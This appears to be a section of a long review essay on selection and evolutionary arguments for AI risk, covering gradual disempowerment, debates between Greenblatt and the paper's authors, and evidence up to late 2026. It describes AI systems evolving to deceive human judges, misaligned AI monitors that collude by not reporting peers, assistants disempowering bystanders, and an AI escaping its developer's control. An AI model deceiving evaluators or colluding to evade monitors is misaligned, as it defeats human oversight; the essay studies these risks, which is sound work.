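Harris's conclusion about AI that people select because it pleases them is less reassuring. He assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever produces copies of itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach. If human judges reward both real ability and successful deception, and the two rewards add together, evolution maximises both.

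Suppose an AI system can earn up to 10 points for ability and up to 3 for deception. The population will move towards 13 points, although the 3 points for deception don't benefit the people who award them. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling human judges but not for exploiting flaws in the tests. His result depends on the two rewards being independent. If people abandon any system they catch deceiving them, a deceptive system can also lose its reward for ability.

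*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) supports his concern. In most cases it simulated, selection for alignment produced deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Only better evaluators combined with tests that adapted over time improved fitness, honesty and true value together.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a population closer to Cowen's market, in which 512 users copy the AI choices of more successful users. With moderate selection and some random change, no single kind of assistant takes over, and the mixture keeps fluctuating around a typical pattern. But the success these users copy may, in some situations, come at other people's expense.

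*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also presents a model in which reciprocity between people and AI makes coexistence easier. The model takes the strength of that reciprocity as given, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether competition would erode it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers punishment as well as exchange. In its model, aligned AI systems leave some of their resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything. As with the inspections Hendrycks proposed, misaligned systems spread unless the expected penalty cancels their advantage. For example, if aligned systems give up 10% of their resources, the penalty must be at least 10%. Monitors that catch 30% of misaligned systems and take 40% of the resources of those they catch impose an expected penalty of 12%, which is enough.

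The result changes if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. With the 12% penalty, misaligned systems die out if they start below about 17% of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they inspect. Lo and Zhao's checkers have a similar threshold, but there the danger is people who skip checking to save themselves the effort.

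Mohseni also asks what people could get from AI that doesn't care about them at all. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI without human help can produce 70% of what it produces with help, it can give up to 30% of the resources to people and still gain from cooperating. At 85%, it can give up only 15%, which is less than people need, so no bargain leaves both sides better off. Making AI more capable doesn't change this calculation if its dependence on people stays the same. Mohseni therefore wants people to track how much AI still depends on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it has become.

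## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of society's need for people

Mohseni asked what AI would still gain from cooperating with people. In January 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud had asked a similar question about whole societies. They argued that people could lose control of their civilisation through many small steps, even if no AI ever tried to take control. The argument has much in common with Critch's production web, and Krueger had written a research agenda with Critch five years earlier. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented a revised version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

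### Six premises

In plain terms, Kulveit and colleagues claim that:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
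4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A carmaker pays its workers because it needs them in the factory, and it builds cars to suit people because they have wages to spend. A government looks after its citizens' health partly because sick people pay little tax and make poor soldiers. None of this requires kindness. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much they depend on being useful because they have never seen a society that didn't need them.

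Machines have taken over jobs for centuries and most people ended up better off, but economies still needed people for other work throughout that time. The historical record is therefore not enough to determine what would happen if economies no longer needed people.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with almost all of this but thought the first premise too generous. In his view, societies often do a terrible job of giving people what they want, and survive because they have so much wealth to waste. He also thought the list should include rebellion, since even a dictator has to keep enough people alive and willing to work and fight, and has to worry about a revolt if he treats them too badly.

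### Economy, culture and state

Firms compete to please people because people have wages to spend. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the labour and then many investment decisions. They expected households to lose purchasing power as labour's share of income fell. A commenter on the paper pointed out that purchasing power would fall only if labour's share fell faster than the economy grew.

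For example, if household spending fell from 60% to 12% of all spending while the economy grew tenfold, households would buy twice as much as before but have less say in what the economy produces. Other buyers, such as firms and governments ordering equipment for their machines, would make up 88% of the market. A farmer selling a field might get a better offer from a data-centre developer than from a housebuilder.

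Culture has also depended on people, because stories, fashions and beliefs could spread only if people passed them on. A belief that quickly killed everyone who held it would die out. AI systems can write and recommend stories, keep people company, and pass material to one another with no person involved, so ideas could keep spreading even if they harmed the people who adopted them. One commenter doubted that this would fool everybody, since people would still choose what to watch and would notice if things had gone obviously wrong. Another replied that by the time the harm was obvious, AI might already have changed what people wanted.

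States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. One co-author stressed in the discussion that a bureaucracy can do only what its staff can think of and are willing to carry out. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. Robot soldiers would have refused only if someone had built them to. Civilian government could lose the same safeguard less visibly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might come to treat human judgment as a bottleneck and remove it to save time.

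The links between these systems could make the change hard to stop. Voters might try to protect jobs by requiring a human driver in every lorry. Haulage firms that had already replaced most of their drivers would have more money to spend on advertising and lobbying against the rule, and the drivers would have less. A union of 100,000 drivers who each paid $500 a year would have $50 million to spend, but only $10 million after firms dismissed four-fifths of them. Each defeat would let firms replace more drivers, which would make the next vote harder to win.

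### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Consider a country where the government taxes wages and profits at 30%. AI triples the size of the economy, but wages fall by three-quarters. The figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| Profits, later mostly from AI firms | $400 billion | $2,850 billion |
| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $900 billion |
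| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Net gain to the treasury from spending $30 billion on schools that raises wages by a fifth | $6 billion | A loss of $21 billion |

The schools now cost the government about 3% of its revenue, down from 10%, so it could afford them more easily than before, but they no longer pay for themselves.

Workers also have less power to threaten the state with a strike. A month-long general strike would once have cost the state at least $15 billion in wage taxes, and more as factories closed, but now it would cost less than $4 billion. An AI company that earns a fifth of all profits can threaten to move abroad and take $171 billion of tax revenue with it, nearly four times what the government collects from all the country's workers.

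Even so, the government won't necessarily neglect people. If voters can still remove it, they can insist that it keep funding schools, so the argument also requires votes to lose some of their power. Zvi doubted that taxation was crucial, because people who pay no income tax can still vote. He thought the state's need for people to turn up for work mattered more.

Kulveit and colleagues' historical evidence includes rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for free health care and many public jobs, although citizens can't vote their rulers out. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people can lack political power than that they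 will be poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place first.

Drago and Laine (2025) develop this comparison further in *The intelligence curse*, a series of essays published that April. They argue that states and firms invested in ordinary people because they needed them for economic and military strength, and that widespread prosperity and political rights followed. If AI did that work instead, elites would have reasons to take power away from everyone else. In this scenario, as in an oil state, someone is still in charge. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that humanity as a whole could lose control.

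The 2026 *Position* paper recommends taxing tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, before governments lose the incentive to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue and giving the money to people. Such a tax could keep people comfortable, but it would not make them needed again, and it would make the government's budget depend even more on AI firms. The payments would last only as long as people had some other way to defend them, such as a constitution that courts and officials still obeyed.

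### How much of this is selection

Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist replacing people to be displaced by those who don't. This is a selection argument, but the competitors are usually firms or states rather than AIs. Their account of culture is also a selection argument, because stories and habits vary and people copy some more than others. The tax example, however, does not depend on selection.

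| | What varies | What gets copied | What spreads | Does any AI have to be selfish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's population of AI systems | The systems | Code, designs and training methods | Traits that win a system more copies | Yes, in his broad sense |
| Competing firms and states | How far they rely on people | Software, business methods and laws | Ways of doing without people | No |
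| Culture | Stories, beliefs and habits | Stories, beliefs and habits | Whatever people and AI pass on | No |
| A state that stops needing workers | Nothing has to | Nothing has to | Nothing has to | No |

The difference in the last column is smaller than it looks, because Hendrycks's definition covers even an obedient program that takes over a manager's job. His story of the chief executive and her AI assistant would fit easily into Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy.

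Doing without people is a simple trait for a firm, so one round of bankruptcies can spread it without cumulative selection. AI makes firms that rely more on people less fit, which in the Price equation means a negative slope of fitness against that reliance. Selection would then reduce reliance on people even if most owners wanted to keep their staff.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to distinguish two ways AI could displace human workers. In one, firms employ both people and machines and gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. This can happen through incentives alone, because no firm has to fail. In the other, each firm uses only people or only machines, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only firms. If buyers care only about price, human-only firms that make a part for $10.00 can survive while machine-only firms charge $10.01, but they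 lose all their customers if the machine-only price falls to $9.99. This second case is a clear example of selection among firms, and the change would be sudden.

The argument does not depend entirely on competition, because it would also apply under a singleton. A world government that got its revenue from taxing AI firms and had automated its police would need its citizens no more than the country in the tax example does, and they could not move to a state that did need them. Bostrom's remedy for selection would therefore do nothing about the loss of bargaining power, and could make it worse.

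### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most discussed objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which resembles Christiano's reply to Critch. If AI systems do what their users want at little extra cost, he argued, users can ask them what will happen under each way of running a company or a country, and reject any that would leave them with no power. Greenblatt thought this didn't require much cooperation. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their own power, and he expected that to be enough for some humans to stay in control.

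One of the co-authors replied that companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that these institutions serve people less well than they seem to. Even a prime minister spends much of the day on duties that come with the office. An AI loyal to such an institution might not help anyone reform it. The co-author imagined an assistant that agrees its user is losing power, but says that advice on destabilising the government would be illegal and offers mental health tips instead.

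Another co-author called Greenblatt's objection a good one and admitted that the paper had not directly addressed it. He thought that whether aligned AI would be enough depended on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is hard, people could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In the discussion of Zvi's post, a co-author gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their states to threats. The co-author wasn't sure which, and said the disagreement came down to whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

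An AI also can't give its users wisdom they don't want. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to keep AI under human oversight, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. This objection is strongest for problems that need nearly everyone to take part, while Greenblatt's answer works better for problems that a few well-advised people can solve for themselves.

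A commenter tried to simplify the dispute by imagining two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and team B adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The commenter expected team A to win, with no humans in control of it. Greenblatt asked why team B could not also survive, and whether keeping humans in control would put it at a one-time or a permanent disadvantage.

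A one-time loss does much less damage than a recurring one. If the teams start out equal and B loses a fifth of its resources once, it keeps 44% of their combined resources. If B falls behind by 2% every month, it has only about 8% after ten years. Greenblatt expected a one-time loss, because people could eventually hand decisions to an AI that they had good reason to trust. His critic expected that checking whether an AI deserved trust would continue to use up resources, and that companies willing to skip the checks would win. Neither had data on the size of the loss, though Critch's point about board meetings supports the critic's version.

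*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) bears on the idea that loyal assistants would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. It tested assistants that each helped one person in small simulated worlds shared with a bystander. The assistants reduced the bystander's power in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the type of assistant. The figure was highest for an assistant that worked out its user's goal and pursued it, and lowest for one that tried to give its user as many options as possible. Simulated grids are much simpler than an economy, but the results show that an assistant can reduce one person's influence by loyally serving another.

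*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who relies on an AI for advice. It measures the person's loss as:

Loss = value attainable alone at the start − expected value attained with the AI

If someone could have achieved 100 units alone, measured by their original goals, and gets 80 by the same measure after years of following advice, the loss is 20. In this model, relying more on the AI can reduce what the person could still achieve without it, even though their goals haven't changed. Greenblatt's argument assumes good advice, which could make the loss zero or negative. But people who depend on an adviser are badly placed to notice when the advice gets worse.

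### Owners and voters

Tyler Cowen's reply to the paper, as Zvi reports it, assumed that people would own all the AI systems and therefore control them. Zvi answered that many owners would deliberately leave their systems unsupervised because supervised ones would earn less. The owners would then keep legal ownership but have little control. A co-author of the paper replied on this point that he already had very little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing.

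Owning something can still be worth a lot to people who don't understand it. Another commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* observed that rich people have long done well without contributing work or thought. But they need courts and officials to enforce their claims, and those institutions have always run on human labour. The precedent is therefore reassuring only if machines enforce property rights as reliably as people have.

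Greenblatt also argued that keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output now and would cost a smaller share in a richer economy. A critic replied that living as comfortably as people do today would take closer to 100% of present output. That share would also fall, to 1% if output grew a hundredfold, so the expense is unlikely to be the obstacle for long. Someone would still have to be willing to pay, and Greenblatt conceded that an ordinary person should not find his view reassuring. He was defending the claim that some humans would keep control, and his critic pointed out that this could mean one to three people.

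Voting is a better safeguard than owning shares because everyone has a vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies through which AI agents would act for human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) disputes this, predicting that elections will continue but governments will find it easier to ignore or manipulate voters. The proposal therefore needs a reason to think that officials will keep obeying election results once they no longer depend on voters.

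### Whether the last step needs misaligned AI

One sceptic in the discussion agreed with the early steps but thought the last one was the familiar alignment problem. Companies and bureaucracies staffed by humans have long taken decisions away from ordinary people. If AI systems then cut out the last humans and act against everyone's wishes, they are, in the sceptic's view, misaligned, and solving alignment would prevent this.

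Another critic asked for a concrete story in which power ended up with AI systems pursuing values that no human held, while people slowly starved. He could imagine a few shareholders or a dictator taking everything, but not everyone losing. He thought complete disempowerment would be prevented if AI systems didn't tell serious lies, nobody gave them strong legal rights before they were trustworthy, and no world war made desperate choices look sensible. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these three conditions failing completely. He expected the condition about rights to weaken first, as competition pushed people to give AI systems more decisions, whatever the law said.

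A third member of the team told a story in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its rules to prioritize world peace, and others national interests. Rival factions keep editing the rules until the AI is devoted to the growth of some part of the government, with everyone else permanently marginalized. The AI ends up not serving most people, though nobody designed it to betray its users, so whether this counts as an alignment failure depends on whose wishes an aligned AI is supposed to follow.

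These replies make a good case that most people could lose their influence, and a much weaker one that everybody could. The least certain step is from lost influence to death. The summary of the January paper warned of human extinction, while the abstract of the July version refers to "the permanent disempowerment of humanity". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the two outcomes separately. It defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and rich. A co-author said in the discussion that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it would make an ordinary AI takeover more likely. On that view, the earlier steps are dangerous even if a misaligned AI is needed at the end.

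### What the evidence of 2026 covers

Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far of how AI assistants affect their users' independence. The team used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the risk that users would form false beliefs, make judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

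Some users had Claude write whole romantic exchanges for them and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe risks became more common in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people who sent feedback may have changed.

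The study also found that users rated the riskier conversations above average. This matters more for selection than the small number of severe cases, because developers use such ratings in training. An AI trait that makes people less independent could spread because people like it, as Heylighen expected of flattery.

The study measures something different from the loss of bargaining power, since a person who takes bad advice about a relationship still has a job and a vote, but Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are connected. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the AI's values more than their human members' values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people value while people still nominally do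 the work.

Evidence about workplaces is even more preliminary. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. That fits the early part of the forecast, but it also fits a future in which people stay in charge as supervisors. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether supervisors can still overrule the machines, and whether companies that let them lose business as a result.

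### Remedies and resistance

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions, speeding up democratic procedures and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Zvi asked how oversight would help if the overseers couldn't follow the decisions and knew that their employers would probably replace them for slowing things down. Rules that applied in only one country would have the same weakness as Bostrom's tax on non-hobbyists.

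The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual disempowerment scenario leaves out most of what people would do about it. It includes feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Real societies contain unions, parties and movements that fight over new technology, and people act on their expectations as well as on events. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could produce a political upheaval long before AI was capable of taking over. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity" and doesn't claim that it would end well.

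By October 2026 the forecast had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), so public alarm is a real possibility. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and argued that economic and political pressure might stop them. Their argument is more convincing late in the process than early on, when firms still need workers and customers. In the tax example, a month-long general strike costs the state at least 5% of its annual revenue before AI takes over the work, and about 0.4% afterwards.

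## Why the argument regained standing, and how far

In 2014 Bostrom gave evolution about four pages of *Superintelligence*. By late 2026, selection arguments and closely related ones had appeared in *PNAS*, at a leading machine-learning conference and on CBS News. This revival began before ChatGPT, whose release by OpenAI in November 2022 set off a very public race among AI companies. Christiano had written about influence-seeking systems in 2019, and Critch had published his story of the production web in March 2021.

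Several other things changed in these years, and their dates help to separate causes from consequences:

| Possible cause | When it became visible | Texts that came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed case for gradual progress | 2018 | None of those from 2019 on |
| Commercial race after ChatGPT | November 2022 | Christiano 2019, Critch and Krueger 2020, Critch 2021 |
| Widely used open-weight models | February 2023 | The same three |
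| Near parity among leading developers | 2024 | The same three and Hendrycks 2023 |
| AI working as many agents | 2025 | The same four |
| Biologists and more economists joining in | 2026 | The same four and "Gradual Disempowerment" |

A development's late date doesn't completely rule it out as a cause, because people can write about what they see coming. Critch described competing automated companies when OpenAI's GPT-3 had no close public rival. But the race hadn't started then, so it can't explain why he expected it.

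### Doubts about a sudden jump

Only the case for gradual progress came early enough to explain the texts of 2019 to 2021. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argued that one party would probably need a large discontinuity, a jump far ahead of the previous trend, to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It judged such a jump quite unlikely in any given technology and found the arguments for treating AI as an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

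*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described how the debate had moved. *Superintelligence* had combined misaligned goals, a sharp jump in capability and a likely catastrophe. Christiano and Grace did not rely on such a jump, but still argued that misaligned AI could end human control of the future.

But Hanson had defended gradual progress in 2008 and Christiano in 2014, and neither started a revival. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests a reason. Hanson expected AI to begin with copied human brains, and his position seemed less relevant once machine learning had advanced much faster than brain copying. Christiano's 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. After that, people could doubt a fast takeoff without believing that AI would begin with copied brains.

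A gradual path leaves time for a population of AI systems to compete, but that doesn't mean selection will change them in important ways. Nor does a gradual path make them safe, as *Continuity Assumptions* points out. The essay also notes that progress can look smooth or abrupt depending on what it is measured against. AlphaZero went from knowing only the rules of chess to playing better than any human within hours, but it played millions of games in that time, so the jump looks much smaller when measured against the amount of training. Calendar time matters more for selection, because rivals and governments have to respond within it.

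*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, apc and Schuett, 2021) helps to date the change in opinion. In August 2020, Clarke and his colleagues asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of these, 75 replied. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". About 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario in which a single hostile AI quickly takes over.

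The single-AI picture had lost ground more than two years before ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence that selection arguments had gained any. Of the other scenarios listed, which were Christiano's two failures, war and deliberate misuse, only Christiano's account of influence-seekers involves selection. Clarke and colleagues also warn that people may have lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario because they now expected some other disaster to happen first, not because they doubted a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* concluded that concerns had "diversified a lot", which seems right.

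### The race after ChatGPT

The commercial race probably did more to enlarge the argument's audience than to shape its content, since readers could now watch companies push one another to move faster. Hendrycks published four months after ChatGPT appeared, but his main historical evidence was the succession from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, which was over by 2017. Effective accelerationism had begun six months before ChatGPT.

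News of a race between AI companies could support Yudkowsky's picture as well as Critch's selection argument, because companies that believe in a fast takeoff have the strongest reason to race. One reader of Adamczewski's summary observed that fear of an arms race depends on people expecting sudden growth that will reward whoever moves first.

### Copying and open weights

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download and run it. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, but the timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, a month before Hendrycks's paper. The early open models were far behind closed ones. Llama 2 got 39.9 on a combined score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed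 that gap until July 2024. So in 2023, the idea that outsiders would copy and adapt the best models was mostly a forecast.

It is a much better description of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each open-weight model came out and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score:

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
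|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. In these figures the lag has not steadily narrowed, but open models have stayed close enough to be worth copying.

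But the lag measures only how capable the original model is, not how many altered versions people make or whether the versions that others copy share some trait. To find out, someone would have to trace which versions were made from which.

Open models also matter for the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls reproduction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The web pages it built could read files from a visitor's computer. That is a serious ability to make publicly available, but a model would need much more to install copies of itself on those computers and keep them running.

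### What near parity shows

Anthropic and Google caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 about a year after its release in March 2023, and the leading companies have stayed close since. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it at the top of the index that Hong used for comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis 2026) uses a different index and also puts Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google close behind.

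Leads this short would be decisive only in an extraordinarily fast takeoff. If release dates reflected progress inside the companies, Anthropic was about eight days ahead in November. For an eight-day lead to become the 10,000-fold advantage Christiano thought a project would need, capability would have to double about every 14 hours. Against an open-weight model 93 days behind, doubling every week would be enough.

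However, release dates can be misleading because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that kept its best model for its own research would look level with its rivals until it revealed its lead, and the kind of fast takeoff Yudkowsky described would probably start in private.

Parity is good evidence of competition. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, which looks like ordinary price pressure. But companies cut prices in response to incentives, and they can do so without any model leaving more successors than another.

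Parity even weakens selection for capability, because in the Price equation a trait that hardly varies can't be selected. Other traits then matter more. Suppose buyers will accept a model that scores up to five points lower if they find it more agreeable. A company that trails by 14 points gains nothing by making its model more agreeable, but once it catches up, agreeableness decides every sale. Whether this is good for people depends on what buyers find agreeable, which could be honesty or flattery.

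Benchmarks can identify traits worth watching, but they can't show that selection is spreading them. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer. This fault evidently didn't stop the model from coming second overall, but it may not have helped either. To show selection, a researcher would have to compare how widely people use models that guess a lot and models that don't, and then check whether their successors guess as often.

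AI models don't always inherit their predecessors' traits. On one coding test, GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, left out key facts more often than GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 14 points lower. If developers can accidentally lose a useful trait between versions a few months apart, they can also lose a harmful one, and such unreliable inheritance slows selection for either kind of trait.

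### Many agents, few lineages

In 2020, before AI agents had much practical use, Critch and Krueger wrote about many AI systems serving many people. Agents have since become common, which has made this subject familiar, but a large number of agents is not necessarily an evolving population.

The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, points out that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and stop. He argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". On this view, running many agents that shut down when their job is done does not create a struggle for existence.

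Drexler is right about agents that pass nothing on to later agents. His description also does not refute Christiano's 2019 argument, in which training selects a way of making decisions inside a model. But some agents do pass something on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about several trends, including evolutionary searches over prompts and models, in which a program tries variants of an agent's instructions or of the model itself and builds the next round from the best. This is selection in the full sense, although people usually still choose the test. They also list agents that reward and deploy themselves, which would leave fewer of the choices to people.

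### Who took up the argument

Hanson is an economist and Bostrom a philosopher, while Krueger, Hendrycks and Duvenaud came from machine learning. Reflecting that background, the newer versions of the argument apply selection to policies in training, models and software rather than colonists or copied brains. This explanation fits the dates, but some of the people were not newcomers. Christiano had argued about singletons in Grace's reading group in 2014. By 2019 he could reason about neural networks, whose training provided a real population rather than an imagined one.

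Biologists mostly took up the argument after it had returned. Boudry and Friederich wrote in answer to Hendrycks, and the PNAS paper, Lo and Zhao's economic model, and Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* all date from 2026. Rainey approaches AI through the theory of major transitions, the rare events in which evolution changes the units it acts on, as when single cells joined to form bodies. Müller and colleagues use the same theory and describe a possible "Life 2.0". These writers have made the argument more precise and given it scientific standing, but they can't have caused a revival that began seven years earlier.

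### One superintelligence, still

The older picture still has its best-known defenders. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everybody, and they illustrate this with a story about a single AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control.

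The book uses natural selection mainly as a comparison with training. Evolution favored human ancestors who reproduced, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception, so training may likewise produce machines that want things nobody intended. This argument is about how one mind gets its goals, so the book is further evidence that an argument can draw heavily on evolution without being a selection argument.

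Forecasts that AI will take over AI research have also revived the idea of a fast takeoff. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, AI systems go from matching the best human programmers to being superintelligent within about a year. The scenario includes a close race between the United States and China, but the two countries' AIs eventually make a deal. Rivalry shapes events in the scenario, but it ends long before selection over many generations could affect them.

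In a reply that Boudry quotes, the project says its later scenario, Plan A, contains "many AIs with many different goals and values". So people who expect rapid progress no longer necessarily expect a single AI. A selection argument would still need to claim that some of those AIs leave more successors than others because of their values.

Claude Fable 5.2's score in November was above the trend set by earlier reasoning models, as one would expect in a fast takeoff. Bogaart and colleagues accept that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they caution that the score is one data point. Faster progress would give selection less calendar time to act, but it would end the competition only if it stayed within one company, and OpenAI roughly caught up within about a week.

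### Whether evolution is still neglected

In April 2026 Müller and colleagues wrote that debates on AI safety had "underappreciated" the possibility of evolvable AI. Boudry agreed in Quillette, though he disputes much of what they say about the danger. He found it strange that most people who predict domineering machines still rely on instrumental convergence, which rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation, even though natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures.

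Boudry mentions that he had only recently come across an essay in which Drexler independently made many of the same points about domestication. If many people had been working on the subject, someone would probably have told him about the essay sooner. This is better evidence of neglect than a writer's own opinion, since writers tend to think their subject is neglected.

The complaint is also narrower than it sounds, because Boudry and the PNAS team mean evolution among AI systems themselves. The companies Critch describes and the states in "Gradual Disempowerment" also replace whoever resists automation, but neither text draws much on evolutionary biology. If those two texts are included, the argument made a substantial return from 2019 onwards, but the work on evolving AI alone consists of Hendrycks's paper, a few replies to it and a cluster of work from 2026.

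No survey shows how many researchers hold either kind of view. The 2020 survey did not include a scenario in which competition gradually displaces people, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It also found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, so many of them may never have encountered the selection argument or the one it is supposed to have replaced.
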